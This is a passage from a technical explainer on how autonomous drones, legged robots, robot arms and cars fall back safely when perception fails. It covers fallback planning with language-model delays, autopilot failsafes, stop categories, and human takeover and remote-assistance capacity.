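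| The machine does not return to normal after an alarm | One false alarm ends the trip |

The first is the hardest for a learned perception system to satisfy. Even a monitor that waits for three alarms in a row violates it, because the machine acts on two bad estimates before it responds. Calibrating the monitor on recorded faults can only limit the probability of a missed fault.

Assuming that the surviving sensors are correct is reasonable for a car that needs 4 seconds to stop, but much less so for a drone that has to fly blind for minutes. Disturbance bounds can be generous, but not so generous that no landing place is large enough. If wind can push a drone sideways at 0.33 m/s, its position is uncertain by 1.3 m either way after 4 seconds, and doubling the assumed speed doubles that uncertainty.

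The fourth condition limits how useful the method is, and Sinha and colleagues leave it to future work. The proof could in principle apply again once the perception system is reliable and a new fallback exists, but the method cannot establish that the fault is gone.

### The drone that crosses a road

Sinha and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated drone that has to reach a point in the air across a road. The simulation has two dimensions, height and horizontal distance, and the road is the strip within 1 unit of the center. The drone's vision system normally places it within a box 10 cm wide. After a fault, the system outputs a random position between −10 and 10.

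If the drone doesn't know its position, it can't stay inside its permitted airspace and has to land, but it must not land on the road. The recovery set therefore has two separate parts, the ground to the right of the road and the ground to the left. As the drone approaches from the right, it slows down and keeps a landing on the right within reach. Once the planner finds a fallback that reaches the left side, the drone switches to it and crosses. If only the right side were available, the drone couldn't go past the last point from which it could still turn back.

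For comparison, another controller flies normally and looks for a fallback only after the fault. It starts its search from the last good position estimate, so it has the drone's approximate position. But by then the drone can't reach either side, and it crash-lands on the road.

In a second test, the drone was landing by camera, and its vision failed after 1.5 seconds. Fallback-Safe MPC broke off the landing and made the drone climb. A controller designed as if perception were always reliable crashed the drone into the ground.

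Both tests gave Fallback-Safe MPC a perfect monitor, so they show how the planning works but not how often the whole system would succeed with a real monitor.

### Choosing among fallbacks while a language model reasons

A single automatic fallback can be a poor choice if the nearest landing site is on fire. AESOP, whose fast anomaly check compares a scene with stored ones, leaves the choice to a slower language model. The difficulty is that options disappear while the model is working. Sinha and colleagues solved this by making all the fallback plans share their commands for K steps, the longest time the model may take:

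u_i(t + k) = u_j(t + k) for all fallbacks i and j, and k from 0 to K

After an anomaly alarm, the drone follows the shared part, which usually means slowing down. When the model's answer arrives, the drone takes the chosen branch, or resumes its task if the model classifies the anomaly as harmless. Unlike Fallback-Safe MPC, AESOP can therefore recover from a false alarm.

In 500 simulated deliveries, the drone could divert to a parking lot or a field, and the planner allowed the model 1.5 seconds to answer.

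| Planner | Reached the place the model chose |
|---|---|
| Looks for a fallback after the alarm | 15% |
| Keeps a fallback available but ignores the model's delay | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

The gap between the last two rows is strong evidence that the plan has to account for the delay. But the 100% figure measures only whether the drone reached the chosen place, not whether the choice was right. In a separate text-based test with an air taxi, GPT-4 with written reasoning called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. AESOP assumes that the drone still has accurate estimates of its position and speed, so its guarantee covers strange situations but not the loss of the position estimate, which Fallback-Safe MPC handles.

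The 1.5 seconds was optimistic. On the real drone, the planner needed only 0.023 seconds, but GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. With 80 m of clear road, and again ignoring delays in the brakes, the example car could wait 3.1 seconds for an answer if it slowed at 1.4 m/s² while waiting. It would then be going about 16 m/s and could still stop in time. With an 18.9-second wait, it would have to stop before the answer came. Sinha and colleagues leave open what the machine should do if the model exceeds its time limit, but a default such as stopping seems essential.

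### Preparing the slow answers in advance

Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, moved most of the slow reasoning to before the alarm. During normal flight, their system, FORTRESS, asks a vision-language model to find places that fit a description such as "empty flat roofs," and stores their coordinates. It also asks a model what could go wrong in the area, such as high temperature or being near people. These are the average times on a small drone:

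| Task | When | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Find possible landing places | Before the alarm | 5.8 s |
| List possible hazards | Before the alarm | 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model |
| Calibrate the hazard check | Before the alarm | 3.9 to 5.4 s |
| Check a place for hazards | After the alarm | 0.011 s |
| Plan a route | After the alarm | 1.28 s |

The hazard check turns a description of the objects near a place into a list of features. It marks the place as unsafe if these features are closer to a listed hazard than the features of nearly all descriptions from safe trips are. For example, it can accept a ladder but reject a person standing on one. The planner then searches for the route whose worst point is least hazardous, and tries another landing place if no route is safe.

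The best version of the check had a balanced accuracy of 0.90 on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, although it missed 18% of unsafe cases. Reasoning models that judged each scene on the spot scored between 0.64 and 0.87. The version that did best on invented boat scenes scored 0.97 there but only 0.73 on the robot's data, so an engineer can't choose a version without testing it on the machine that will use it.

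In a city simulator, FORTRESS produced safe landing plans more often than a planner derived from AESOP that did not avoid such hazards. But FORTRESS plans the route after the alarm and doesn't adjust normal flight to keep the stored places within reach, so it lacks AESOP's guarantee that a fallback is still possible. A car at 20 m/s would travel about 26 m while FORTRESS planned its route. The landing places have to be stationary, and Ganai and colleagues leave fallbacks such as merging into moving traffic to later work.

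### Newer systems for boats and cars

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) adapts AESOP's two stages to a small autonomous boat. Software draws several short open-water paths on the camera image, and a vision-language model picks one or tells the boat to hold its position. An operator on shore can take over at any time. In 40 harbor scenes, people judged the model's choice acceptable 68% of the time, compared with 45% for always holding position and 50% for always taking the path farthest to starboard. The model's advantage is uncertain because, with so few scenes, its 95% interval is 52% to 80%.

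The models were better at describing scenes than at choosing paths, and their mistakes were mostly about small details such as a diver's flag or a distant person in the water. Each answer took about 16 seconds, or about 30 seconds with the model used in a trial on the water. In 30 seconds, a boat moving at 1 knot covers 15 m, while the example car would cover 600 m.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system for simulated cars that calls a language model only when the normal planner produces no acceptable path. Fixed rules check each proposed path for collisions, lane keeping and progress. If every path fails, the model picks a maneuver, such as braking, passing the obstacle or reversing, and the same rules check it before the car carries it out. On routes with rare hazards, collisions with pedestrians and animals almost disappeared. Most of that improvement came from an added detection system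 that found pedestrians and animals the original one had missed, rather than from the language model. Some runs ended with the car stopped because no maneuver passed the check.

*Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026) suggests how a car should use a late answer. It simulated a delivery robot with a stand-in for a language model that always picked the best path but answered late. When the robot just followed that path, its success rate collapsed at delays above 2 seconds and was near zero at 4. When a fast planner combined the late choice with its own current scores, the success rate stayed above 80% even at 5 seconds. These figures are a best case because a real model would also make wrong choices.

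*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested driving models that had to produce each plan within half a second. If a plan was late, the car repeated its last command. Under this rule, one model, SimLingo, collided on 80% to 90% of routes. Freezing its camera image for up to 3 seconds, while it kept planning with current speed and position, barely changed the collision rate. Repeating old commands was far more dangerous than planning from old images, which supports AESOP's design of a fast planner that keeps running while the slow model works.

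### What the preparation costs

A machine that always keeps a fallback open gives up some performance on every trip, even when nothing fails. The drone slows before the road, and the car slows before the railway crossing in fog. *AutoAgent0* made rides less comfortable. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) argues that researchers should report how often a robot uses its fallbacks alongside its collision rate, since a robot that stays safe only by repeatedly stopping is not useful.

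How much the need for a safe fallback restricts the machine depends heavily on how many fallbacks the planner considers. Zheng and colleagues note that using one fixed backup maneuver generally shrinks the region in which the machine can operate. A second fallback can enlarge that region, as the landing area across the road did for the drone. But each additional fallback requires the planner to compute another plan at every step, and a planner that drops unlikely cases to save time may drop one that then occurs.

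Sometimes no good fallback exists. A car that accepts only shoulder stops could never enter a 2 km tunnel without a shoulder. If the designer adds stopping in the lane to the recovery set, the car can drive through, and the theorem still holds. But the designer has then decided that a stationary car in a tunnel is safe enough, and the proof doesn't show whether that decision is right.

### Other road users

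Unlike an aircraft parked on an empty runway, a car stopped on a highway is safe only if other drivers avoid it. Zheng and colleagues point out that guarantees for fail-safe maneuvers often assume that other road users behave as modeled, for example by obeying traffic rules. If they don't, the maneuver might cause a collision. This is the most serious objection to using such guarantees for cars, because no onboard calculation can make other road users behave as modeled.

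Assuming the worst about every driver also fails, because if any of them might swerve into the car at any moment, no plan is safe and the car never moves. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem. It is more practical to account for other drivers' likely reactions in the fallback. For example, if a driver following 20 m behind at the same speed takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², the example car can brake at up to 4 m/s² without being hit, so it needs at least 50 m of clear road ahead to stop.

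If the driver behind takes 3 seconds to react, the braking limit falls to about 2.4 m/s² and the car needs 85 m to stop, more than its 80 m sensing range. It then can't stop within that range without risking a collision from behind. The planner has to make more room beforehand, by slowing gradually or changing lanes while its sensors still work. If it can't detect what is behind, it can assume that a car is there. Zheng and colleagues describe fallback planners that similarly fill blind spots with imaginary obstacles. The planner still has to assume a reaction time for the imaginary driver, and a real driver looking at a phone may take longer.

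## Drones, legged robots and arms that cannot simply stop

A car can brake and stay where it is, but drones, legged robots and robot arms usually need a fallback that involves another movement. A drone falls if its motors are off, a humanoid topples over if it freezes in mid-step, and an arm that freezes may keep someone's hand pinned. Ferreira and colleagues note that the default responses to a perception alarm are to give a person control or to brake, and that simple controllers that work without learned perception are hard to design.

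These robots can make that movement because their internal sensors keep working when a camera fails. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures rotation and acceleration, joint encoders measure the angles of leg and arm joints, and motor currents give a rough measure of force.

### Hovering, returning, landing and parachutes

A drone that loses power at a height of 50 m hits the ground 3.2 seconds later at about 31 m/s, ignoring air resistance. It therefore has to keep flying or slow its fall, and its options depend on what it can still measure:

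| Response | What the drone must measure | Battery it needs | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | Tilt, height, and position or velocity | Full flight power the whole time | The battery runs down |
| Return home | Tilt, height, and its position relative to home | Enough for the trip and the landing | Obstacles on the way |
| Land on the spot | Tilt, height, and local position | Enough for the descent | Whatever is below |
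| Descend without a position | Tilt and vertical speed | Enough for the descent | Sideways drift |
| Open a parachute | Only that it needs one | Almost none | Wind, and too little height for the parachute to open |

Suppose a drone is 1.5 km from home at a height of 50 m, flies at 10 m/s and descends at 1 m/s. Returning and landing takes 200 seconds, while landing on the spot takes 50. A parachute that falls at 5 m/s brings the drone down in 10 seconds, but a 5 m/s wind carries it 50 m sideways in that time.

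A drone that descends without a position estimate also drifts. If its estimate of level is off by 1 degree, it accelerates sideways at 0.17 m/s² and moves almost 9 m in the first 10 seconds, even without wind. A drone that loses only its view of obstacles can still hover, or move sideways until its images improve, as the forest drone did.

### The failsafe order in PX4

PX4 is a widely used open-source autopilot. Its *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists the possible responses to a failure in order of severity: do nothing, warn, hold position, return, land, stop the motors, and terminate the flight. Termination switches off all controllers and sets the outputs to preset values, which can release a parachute. For most failures, the drone first holds its position for a set time so that the operator can intervene. If several failures occur together, PX4 takes the most severe of their assigned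 responses.

Severity in this list isn't the same as danger. Landing ranks above returning, but over a busy road, returning is probably safer.

When a drone on an autonomous flight loses its position estimate, PX4 works through three responses:

1. **Return**, if the drone still has a valid global position and a stored home position.
2. **Land**, if it has only a local position estimate.
3. **Descend**, if it has no position estimate.

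A fixed-wing aircraft can't hover, so before descending it circles at a constant bank angle for a set time in case the position estimate comes back. The development version of PX4 can terminate the flight instead of descending, an option for unpiloted aircraft that carry a parachute.

The order is sensible, but it helps only if PX4 detects the failure. PX4 rejects the position estimate of a hovering drone when no sensor has supplied position or speed data for too long, or when the estimated error exceeds a limit. A camera that keeps sending wrong positions with high confidence could pass both checks. Ingenuity's mistimed pictures would have passed a check for missing data because they kept arriving.

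PX4 can catch some of these errors by comparing the positions from two satellite receivers. By default, it detects a mismatch if they differ by more than 5 m horizontally or 10 m vertically, and in flight the difference has to last 2 seconds. The default response is only a warning, but the operator can choose a return or landing instead. The drone then holds first, and resumes its mission if the positions match again during the hold. Once the return or landing has begun, it continues even if the mismatch clears.

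A position fault can also disable one of PX4's battery failsafes, which sends the drone home when the remaining flight time falls to the time needed for the trip. This failsafe never triggers without a valid global position, and PX4 doesn't warn that it is inactive. The drone then has only its fixed battery limits, which don't account for its distance from home.

A pilot can stop the motors at once with a kill switch. The motors restart if the pilot reverses the switch within 5 seconds, but a drone that falls from below about 120 m hits the ground before the 5 seconds are up.

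ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* describes a system that can enforce an altitude limit. If the barometer is unhealthy for 5 seconds, the system by default terminates the flight immediately. The operator can instead let it use satellite altitude, with a suggested safety margin of 200 m. Immediate termination keeps the aircraft from straying into other air traffic, but it guarantees a crash or an unplanned descent.

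### Choosing a landing zone by camera

Landing on the spot is dangerous in a city, so researchers have tried to let drones choose a better place from the air. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, describe a system that works from one picture taken at a height of about 50 m:

1. A neural network labels every pixel as a category such as road, building, tree, person or low vegetation.
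2. The software discards every place with a road, vehicle or building within a safety radius. The radius is 2 m, multiplied by 1.7 to allow for errors in the drone's height and camera angle.
3. It ranks the remaining places by what they contain and how far they are from the forbidden categories. Grass ranks best. Trees rank worst because they can hide what is underneath.
4. A monitor checks the best place. If the monitor rejects it, the software tries the next.
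5. The drone flies to the first place that passes and opens a parachute there. If none passes, it opens the parachute where it is.

People count as a low hazard in this ranking because the parachute slows the drone. When the researchers gave the software correct labels, it made no errors, so the main risk is that the network mislabels something.

The main monitor runs the same network again on a small area around the chosen place, this time at full resolution. Processing the whole picture this way would take about a minute. The researchers tested the system on 70 pictures, first unaltered and then with several simulated faults. They gave each landing place a hazard score of 1 if it contained a forbidden category and at most 0.5 otherwise. These are the average reductions, compared with opening the parachute on the spot:

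| Pictures | Reduction from choosing a zone | Further reduction from the monitor | Unsafe zones rejected | Safe zones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.50 | 0.14 | 82% | 11% |
| Changed brightness | 0.40 | 0.14 | 86% | 17% |
| Fog | 0.33 | 0.10 | 66% | 20% |
| Motion blur | 0.32 | 0.03 | 94% | 51% |

Choosing a zone helped in every condition, so a flawed fallback was still much better than none. But the choice and the monitor depend on the same camera and network. In fog, the choice got worse and the monitor missed a third of the unsafe zones. With motion blur, the monitor rejected so many safe zones that it hardly improved the result.

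More monitoring didn't reliably help. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly, raised the average checking time from 0.5–2.6 seconds to 29–41 seconds and had almost no effect on safety. When the pictures had shifted pixels, combining all the monitors caught 82% of unsafe zones instead of 70%, but it also rejected nearly twice as many safe zones, so the further reduction in hazard fell from 0.13 to 0.05.

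Guerin and colleagues found the same problem when they used emergency landing to illustrate their safety gain measure. On 420 pictures, the full-resolution monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when they scored each zone separately, but only about a third (0.108 out of 0.320) when they compared the zones the drone would have used.

These tests used pictures, with no flights, and the default landing spot was outside the camera's view, so the researchers used a nearby area instead. The same team's earlier study, *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021), reported that its monitor caught large areas of road that the network had missed, but let through many regions containing roads. The team suggested adding public map data. Fog doesn't affect a map, but the drone has to know its position to use one. A drone with both could use the camera if it lost satellite navigation, and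 the map if the camera failed.

### Why a legged robot can fall when it stops

A motionless robot stays upright if its center of mass is above the area enclosed by its feet. A four-legged robot with all its feet on the ground can usually lock its joints and remain standing. When it trots, only two feet touch the ground at a time, so freezing can tip it over.

A two-legged robot has much less margin. Once its center of mass passes the edge of its foot, it falls like an upside-down pendulum. In a simple model, the distance x past the edge grows as:

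x(t) = x₀ cosh(t/T), where T = √(h/g)

Here x₀ is the starting distance, h is the height of the center of mass and g is gravity. For a humanoid with h = 0.9 m, T is 0.3 seconds. If it freezes with its center of mass 2 cm past the edge, the center of mass is about 27 cm past the edge one second later.

A walking robot has even less time because it is already moving. To stop, it has to place its foot v × T ahead of its center of mass, where v is its speed and T is about 0.3 s. At 1 m/s this distance is 30 cm, so stopping safely requires another step, onto ground the robot may no longer be able to see.

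Cutting the power makes the joints go limp. If a 65 kg humanoid collapses and its center of mass drops 0.7 m, the fall releases about 450 joules. If it topples stiffly like a 1.7 m pole, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s. Anyone within reach of the fall could be badly hurt, even if the robot had stopped because it detected them.

### Walking without a reliable terrain map

Legged robots can keep their balance without cameras by using the IMU, joint encoders and foot contacts. They move more slowly this way, because they have to sense each change in the ground by touch before they can adapt.

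In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), Miki, Lee and colleagues trained a neural network to control the four-legged robot ANYmal using measurements from the robot's body and a map of ground heights around its feet. They corrupted the map during simulated training, so the network learned how much to rely on it in different situations. The network gives the map less weight when it conflicts with the body measurements.

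In one test, the robot stepped on a soft object that looked solid, and the controller corrected its estimate of the ground after contact. The controller also handled a transparent obstacle missing from the map. With its sensors covered, the robot could no longer anticipate stairs but still climbed them. It completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people.

This fallback needs no separate alarm or threshold, so there is no abrupt switch between modes. But touch can't reveal a hole until a foot is in it. *Resilient Legged Local Navigation* (2024) extended the idea to choosing a path. Its controller learned to react when the robot felt obstacles or pits missing from the map, and its success rate was more than 30% higher than planners with hand-written rules achieved. On a platform with an unguarded edge, a robot that has lost its map should still stand in place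 and then lie down instead of exploring.

### Sitting, kneeling and falling

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the company added a safety controller outside Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot, but communication problems could then make the robot fall. Engineers later put a safety computer on board.

Agility Robotics also added a category 1 stop to its humanoid robot Digit. This type of stop keeps the motors powered while the machine comes to rest and only then removes power. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that Digit's motors stay on until the robot can stop without falling over.

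The next version, Digit 5, is designed to work close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). It can move out of a person's way, stand still or sit down, depending on the kind of human presence it detects. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a company video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes around a corner.

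Kneeling is a good fallback because the robot has a shorter distance to fall and can then switch off its motors. A video doesn't show how often this works. The robot kneels only if it detects a person, so a perception alarm should also make it kneel when it can no longer detect whether anyone is nearby.

Kneeling also requires working motors, a functioning balance controller and a clear patch of floor. Carrying a load makes kneeling harder. Digit 5 can lift about 23 kg. If a 65 kg robot holds that much 40 cm in front of its body, the combined center of mass moves forward about 10 cm, which could bring it close to the front edge of the feet.

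Some falls are unavoidable, so engineers also try to make them less damaging. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid that takes over when a fall becomes inevitable and protects parts such as the head and hands. Compared with unprotected falls, it cut peak contact forces by 68% and nearly eliminated impacts on vulnerable parts. These results measure damage to the robot, and a fall that protects it could still injure someone nearby.

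### Standards for balancing robots in 2026

Standards for industrial robots have traditionally treated removing power as the safe response, which doesn't suit a robot that needs power to stand. ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft. ISO's working draft for other industrial mobile robots excludes balancing robots and leaves them to ISO 25785-1. According to the German standards body DIN, work on a European version of ISO 25785-1 began in January 2026.

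The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it wouldn't apply to a humanoid in a home or shop. It also excludes robots that a person drives continuously and robots that carry loads such as molten metal or acid. A second part will cover how companies install and use the robots.

A new international standard tests how well walking robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles, according to *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. A robot that handles stairs well is less likely to fall, but it may still be unsafe when its perception fails. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that standards were lagging behind the technology and received less attention than physical safety.

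### Stop categories for robot arms

A robot arm bolted to the floor won't fall over, but whatever it is holding or touching can still make a stop dangerous. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop:

| Category | What happens | Effect on an arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off immediately | Brakes clamp the joints, and a powered gripper may open |
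| 1 | The motors slow the machine, then power goes off | The arm stops smoothly, but the gripper may still open afterward |
| 2 | The motors slow the machine and power stays on | The arm can hold its position and its grip |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because a person may need to be sure the machine can't move again. If only the camera has failed, a category 2 stop is often better, since the joints and gripper still work.

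### Held loads, trapped hands, hot liquids and surgical tools

Suppose a gripper holds a 5 kg part between two fingers by friction alone. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 49 N to hold it. If the arm then brakes at 10 m/s² while moving sideways, along the fingers' surfaces, the required force rises to 70 N. A gripper set to 60 N would hold the part during normal movement but drop it during a hard stop. The arm should therefore brake more gently if nobody is in its path, and later lower the part onto a surface whose position is already known.

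A gripper with springs that keep it closed won't drop its load in a power cut, but the springs will also keep someone's fingers trapped if the gripper has closed on them.

Stopping is also the wrong final response when an arm has pinned a hand against a table, because the brakes can hold the arm there and maintain the pressure. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people, limits steady force on a hand to 140 N and models the hand as a spring with a stiffness of 75 N per millimeter. In this model, the force reaches the limit after less than 2 mm of squeezing. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels 5 mm during a reaction time of 20 milliseconds, enough to raise the force to 375 N.

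Without a camera, the arm can detect the contact from its motor currents and back away along the path it came by. It should move only a short distance, because someone may have put another hand behind it. If it can't move, people nearby need a way to release the brakes and push it by hand.

Liquids add another difficulty. If an arm freezes while pouring hot water, the water keeps flowing. The arm should first tip the container upright, which it can do using its joint angles. A full cup also limits how hard the arm can brake. When a cup slows at a rate a, the liquid's surface tilts by an angle θ:

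tan θ = a/g

In a cup 8 cm wide and filled to 2 cm below the rim, the liquid reaches the rim at a steady deceleration of about 4.9 m/s². If the arm starts braking suddenly at the same deceleration, the liquid sloshes roughly twice as high, so the arm should brake at less than about 2.5 m/s² to avoid a spill.

A surgical robot's response should depend on what each tool is doing. The robot should immediately turn off the energy to a cutting or burning tool, but keep a clamp on an artery closed. Holding a tool rigidly can tear tissue because the patient keeps breathing, which can move the liver by more than a centimeter. Pulling out a tool that is gripping something can also cause an injury. A reasonable default is to stop cutting, keep any clamps closed and let the other tools yield slightly to pressure while the surgeon decides what to do.

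### Arms that lose sight of an object

An arm can block its own camera by reaching for something. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that cameras, joint encoders and touch sensors supply different information. An image can show an object's shape but not how slippery it is, and a gripper can close without holding the object securely. If the arm hasn't touched the object yet, the simplest fallback is to back away until the camera can see it again. If it is already holding the object, backing away may be dangerous, and touch and force readings become more useful.

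*Detect, Reject, Correct* (2021) describes a way to switch between these sources automatically. Its model reconstructs the data from each sensor and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of corruption. It then discards that sensor and fills in the missing information from the others. Robots could still carry out tasks involving contact, even with kinds of corruption that were absent from training. But a robot can complete its task and still cause harm. For example, an arm can insert a part by touch and hit a hand that only the camera could have detected.

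The table compares typical cases. The times are rough estimates based on the examples above.

| Machine and fault | Surviving sensors | Time available | Fallback | Main remaining hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone without satellite position | Camera, IMU, barometer | Minutes, until the battery runs low | Choose a landing zone by camera | A road or building with the wrong label |
| Drone without any position | IMU, barometer | Seconds before it drifts several meters | Descend or open a parachute | People or traffic below |
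| Four-legged robot without a terrain map | IMU, joint encoders, foot contacts | Long if standing, under a second if trotting | Walk slowly by touch, or stand and lie down | Holes and edges |
| Walking humanoid without cameras | IMU, joint encoders, foot contacts | About 0.3 seconds | Take a step, stop, then kneel | Falling on someone |
| Arm holding a part without a camera | Joint encoders, grip force | As long as power and grip last | Category 2 stop, then lower the part | Dropping the part |
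| Arm pressing on a hand | Joint encoders, motor currents | Milliseconds | Back away a short distance | Pinching something behind it |
| Arm pouring hot liquid without a camera | Joint encoders | About a second | Tip the container upright, then stop gently | Scalding someone |
| Surgical arm without an image | Joint encoders, sometimes tool force | Seconds, because the patient is breathing | Stop cutting, keep clamps closed, yield to pressure | Torn tissue or bleeding |

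## Handing over to a driver or a remote operator

When a machine can't resolve a problem on its own, it can call a person, either a driver in the vehicle or an operator somewhere else. Engineers should treat that person like any other backup component, which has a delay, an error rate and limited capacity.

### From the alert to competent control

A takeover request is an alert for the person in the driver's seat to resume control. If the driver is reading a phone, they have to notice the alert, look up, put the phone down, and get their hands on the wheel and a foot on the pedals. Then they have to work out what is around the car and what has gone wrong, choose a response, and carry it out. A driver can grab the wheel within a couple of seconds and still not know why the car issued the alert.

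Most experiments measure how long drivers take to first respond. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing a task that needed their eyes. They were faster if the situation was urgent, if the alert used sound or vibration, or if they had already taken over once in the same experiment. That last effect probably makes the times shorter than in real driving, where a takeover request might come months after the previous one. Because the 520 figures are averages, the slowest drivers also took longer than they suggest.

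Regaining full control takes much longer. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues switched off the automation in a driving simulator and measured how steadily people steered afterward.

| What the researchers measured | Time | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| First response, mean across 129 studies | 2.72 s | 54 m |
| Resuming control with no urgency (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) | 1.9 to 25.7 s | 38 to 514 m |
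| Steering steadily again (Merat and colleagues) | 35 to 40 s | 700 to 800 m |

Weaver and DeLucia (2022) combined 51 experiments in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*. Drivers took over less well when they had been doing something else, especially something that used the same abilities as driving, such as reading. There was weak evidence that they also did worse when they had less time. Extra information during the takeover made no measurable difference, so adding detail to a warning probably won't make up for giving it late.

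### The 10-second rule and the 2-second budget

The UN's lane-keeping rules, Regulation 157, let drivers look away from the road but require them to remain available. The car checks that they are seated and belted, and monitors them for signs of activity such as blinking or head movements. When it issues a takeover request, it must keep driving and make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds.

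The 10 seconds that the car must normally wait before it begins to stop are enough for most first responses, but not for steady steering. They are also five times the example car's budget when perception fails completely and the car knows only that the next 80 m were clear. If the car kept its speed for those 10 seconds and the driver then braked fully, it would need 240 m of clear road. With 80 m, it could travel at only about 7.5 m/s (27 km/h).

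Even an average first response is too slow. If the request comes immediately and the driver brakes 2.72 seconds later, the car has 26 m left but needs 40 m to stop, so it reaches the end of the known road at 12 m/s. The car should start braking when it sends the request. At 2.5 m/s², it stops within the 80 m in 8 seconds, ignoring delays in the brakes. The driver can take over during those 8 seconds, but the car doesn't rely on that to stop in time.

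Takeover requests suit problems the car can predict, such as reaching the end of its approved road in 30 seconds, or problems that leave it able to drive until a human takes over.

### Silent failures and attention

If the monitor misses a fault, it raises no alert, and only someone already watching the road can intervene. That person also has to realize that the car isn't going to respond. Suppose the example car normally begins to brake gently 80 m from stopped traffic. If it doesn't, the driver might wait a second to be sure and need another second to brake, which leaves exactly the 40 m the car needs to stop. If the driver is looking at a screen for one more second, the car hits the traffic at about 14 m/s.

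People pay less attention as they learn to trust the automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, studied 20 drivers who used driver-assistance systems for a month. Those whose car had lane centering were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning. In the fatal Tempe crash, Uber's safety driver was looking at her phone even though her job was to watch the road.

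Drivers who are watching the road may still fail to take over in time. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track. At the end of the drive, the car did not act to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its lane. Twenty-one people (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it, even though the researchers had explained the system's limits. Apparently they expected the car to avoid it. A late alert, as in the Tesla crashes under investigation, helps a driver little more than no alert.

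### How remote assistance works

A driverless taxi has no driver to hand over to, so it calls a remote operator. In remote driving, the operator steers and brakes over a network, so the car has no driver if the connection drops. If the video and the commands together take 0.25 seconds to travel, the delay adds 5 m to the distance a car at 20 m/s covers while the operator reacts.

In remote assistance, the operator only gives advice or approval. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes assistants who answer questions, point out closed lanes or suggest a path, while the car's software keeps control and can reject the suggestion. A typical request might go like this, with invented times:

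| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The car recognizes a problem, stops and sends a question with live video | 5 s |
| The request waits for a free assistant | 5 s |
| The assistant studies the scene | 15 s |
| The assistant answers, and the answer reaches the car | 5 s |
| The car checks the answer against its own sensors and moves | 2 s |

The total is 32 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s would travel 640 m. The car therefore has to reach a safe state before it requests help, and it needs a default response in case no answer comes. Network delay matters little because a stopped car can wait another quarter of a second. The remote assistant, having just been looking at a different street, needs most of the 32 seconds.

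Remote assistants also make mistakes. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, sent a query to a remote assistant about whether a school bus ahead had its signals on. According to the NTSB, the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. The car's caution was justified, but the human check overrode it. A sensible rule would require stronger evidence for an answer that lets a car proceed than for one that keeps it waiting.

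Remote assistance, like a takeover request, only helps if the car detects its own problem. In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, too few to watch each car continuously for problems it fails to detect.

### When hundreds of cars ask at once

One assistant can serve many cars only if the cars need help at different times. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, 40 assistants who spend 30 seconds on each request can answer 80 requests a minute. If each car requests help once an hour on a normal day, the fleet makes about 17 requests a minute, which keeps only about 8 assistants busy on average.

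Now suppose a power cut turns off the traffic signals in a district with 500 of the cars, and every car stops at a dark signal and asks whether it can cross. If they all ask together, answering the last one takes over 6 minutes. By then, the first cars have reached other dark signals and asked again. If a car drives for 2 minutes between dark signals, the average wait settles at:

wait = cars / answers per minute − driving time − answering time
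wait = 500/80 − 2 − 0.5 = 3.75 minutes

About 300 of the 500 cars are then waiting at any moment (80 × 3.75). In reality it would be worse, because waiting cars block other cars and assistants need longer to understand a crowded intersection. If each answer takes a minute instead of 30 seconds, the average wait rises to 9.5 minutes.

To remove the queue by hiring, the company would need at least 100 assistants, most of whom would have little to do on normal days. Having the cars ask for help less often works better. If they handled four out of five dark signals on their own, they would make about 48 requests a minute, well within the capacity of the original 40 assistants. The company could also send all 500 cars one message telling them that the signals are out and to treat each intersection as a four-way stop.

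Calculating remote operator capacity from average demand is a mistake, because a power cut can affect every car at once, much as heavy rain can affect every sensor.

### The San Francisco power outage

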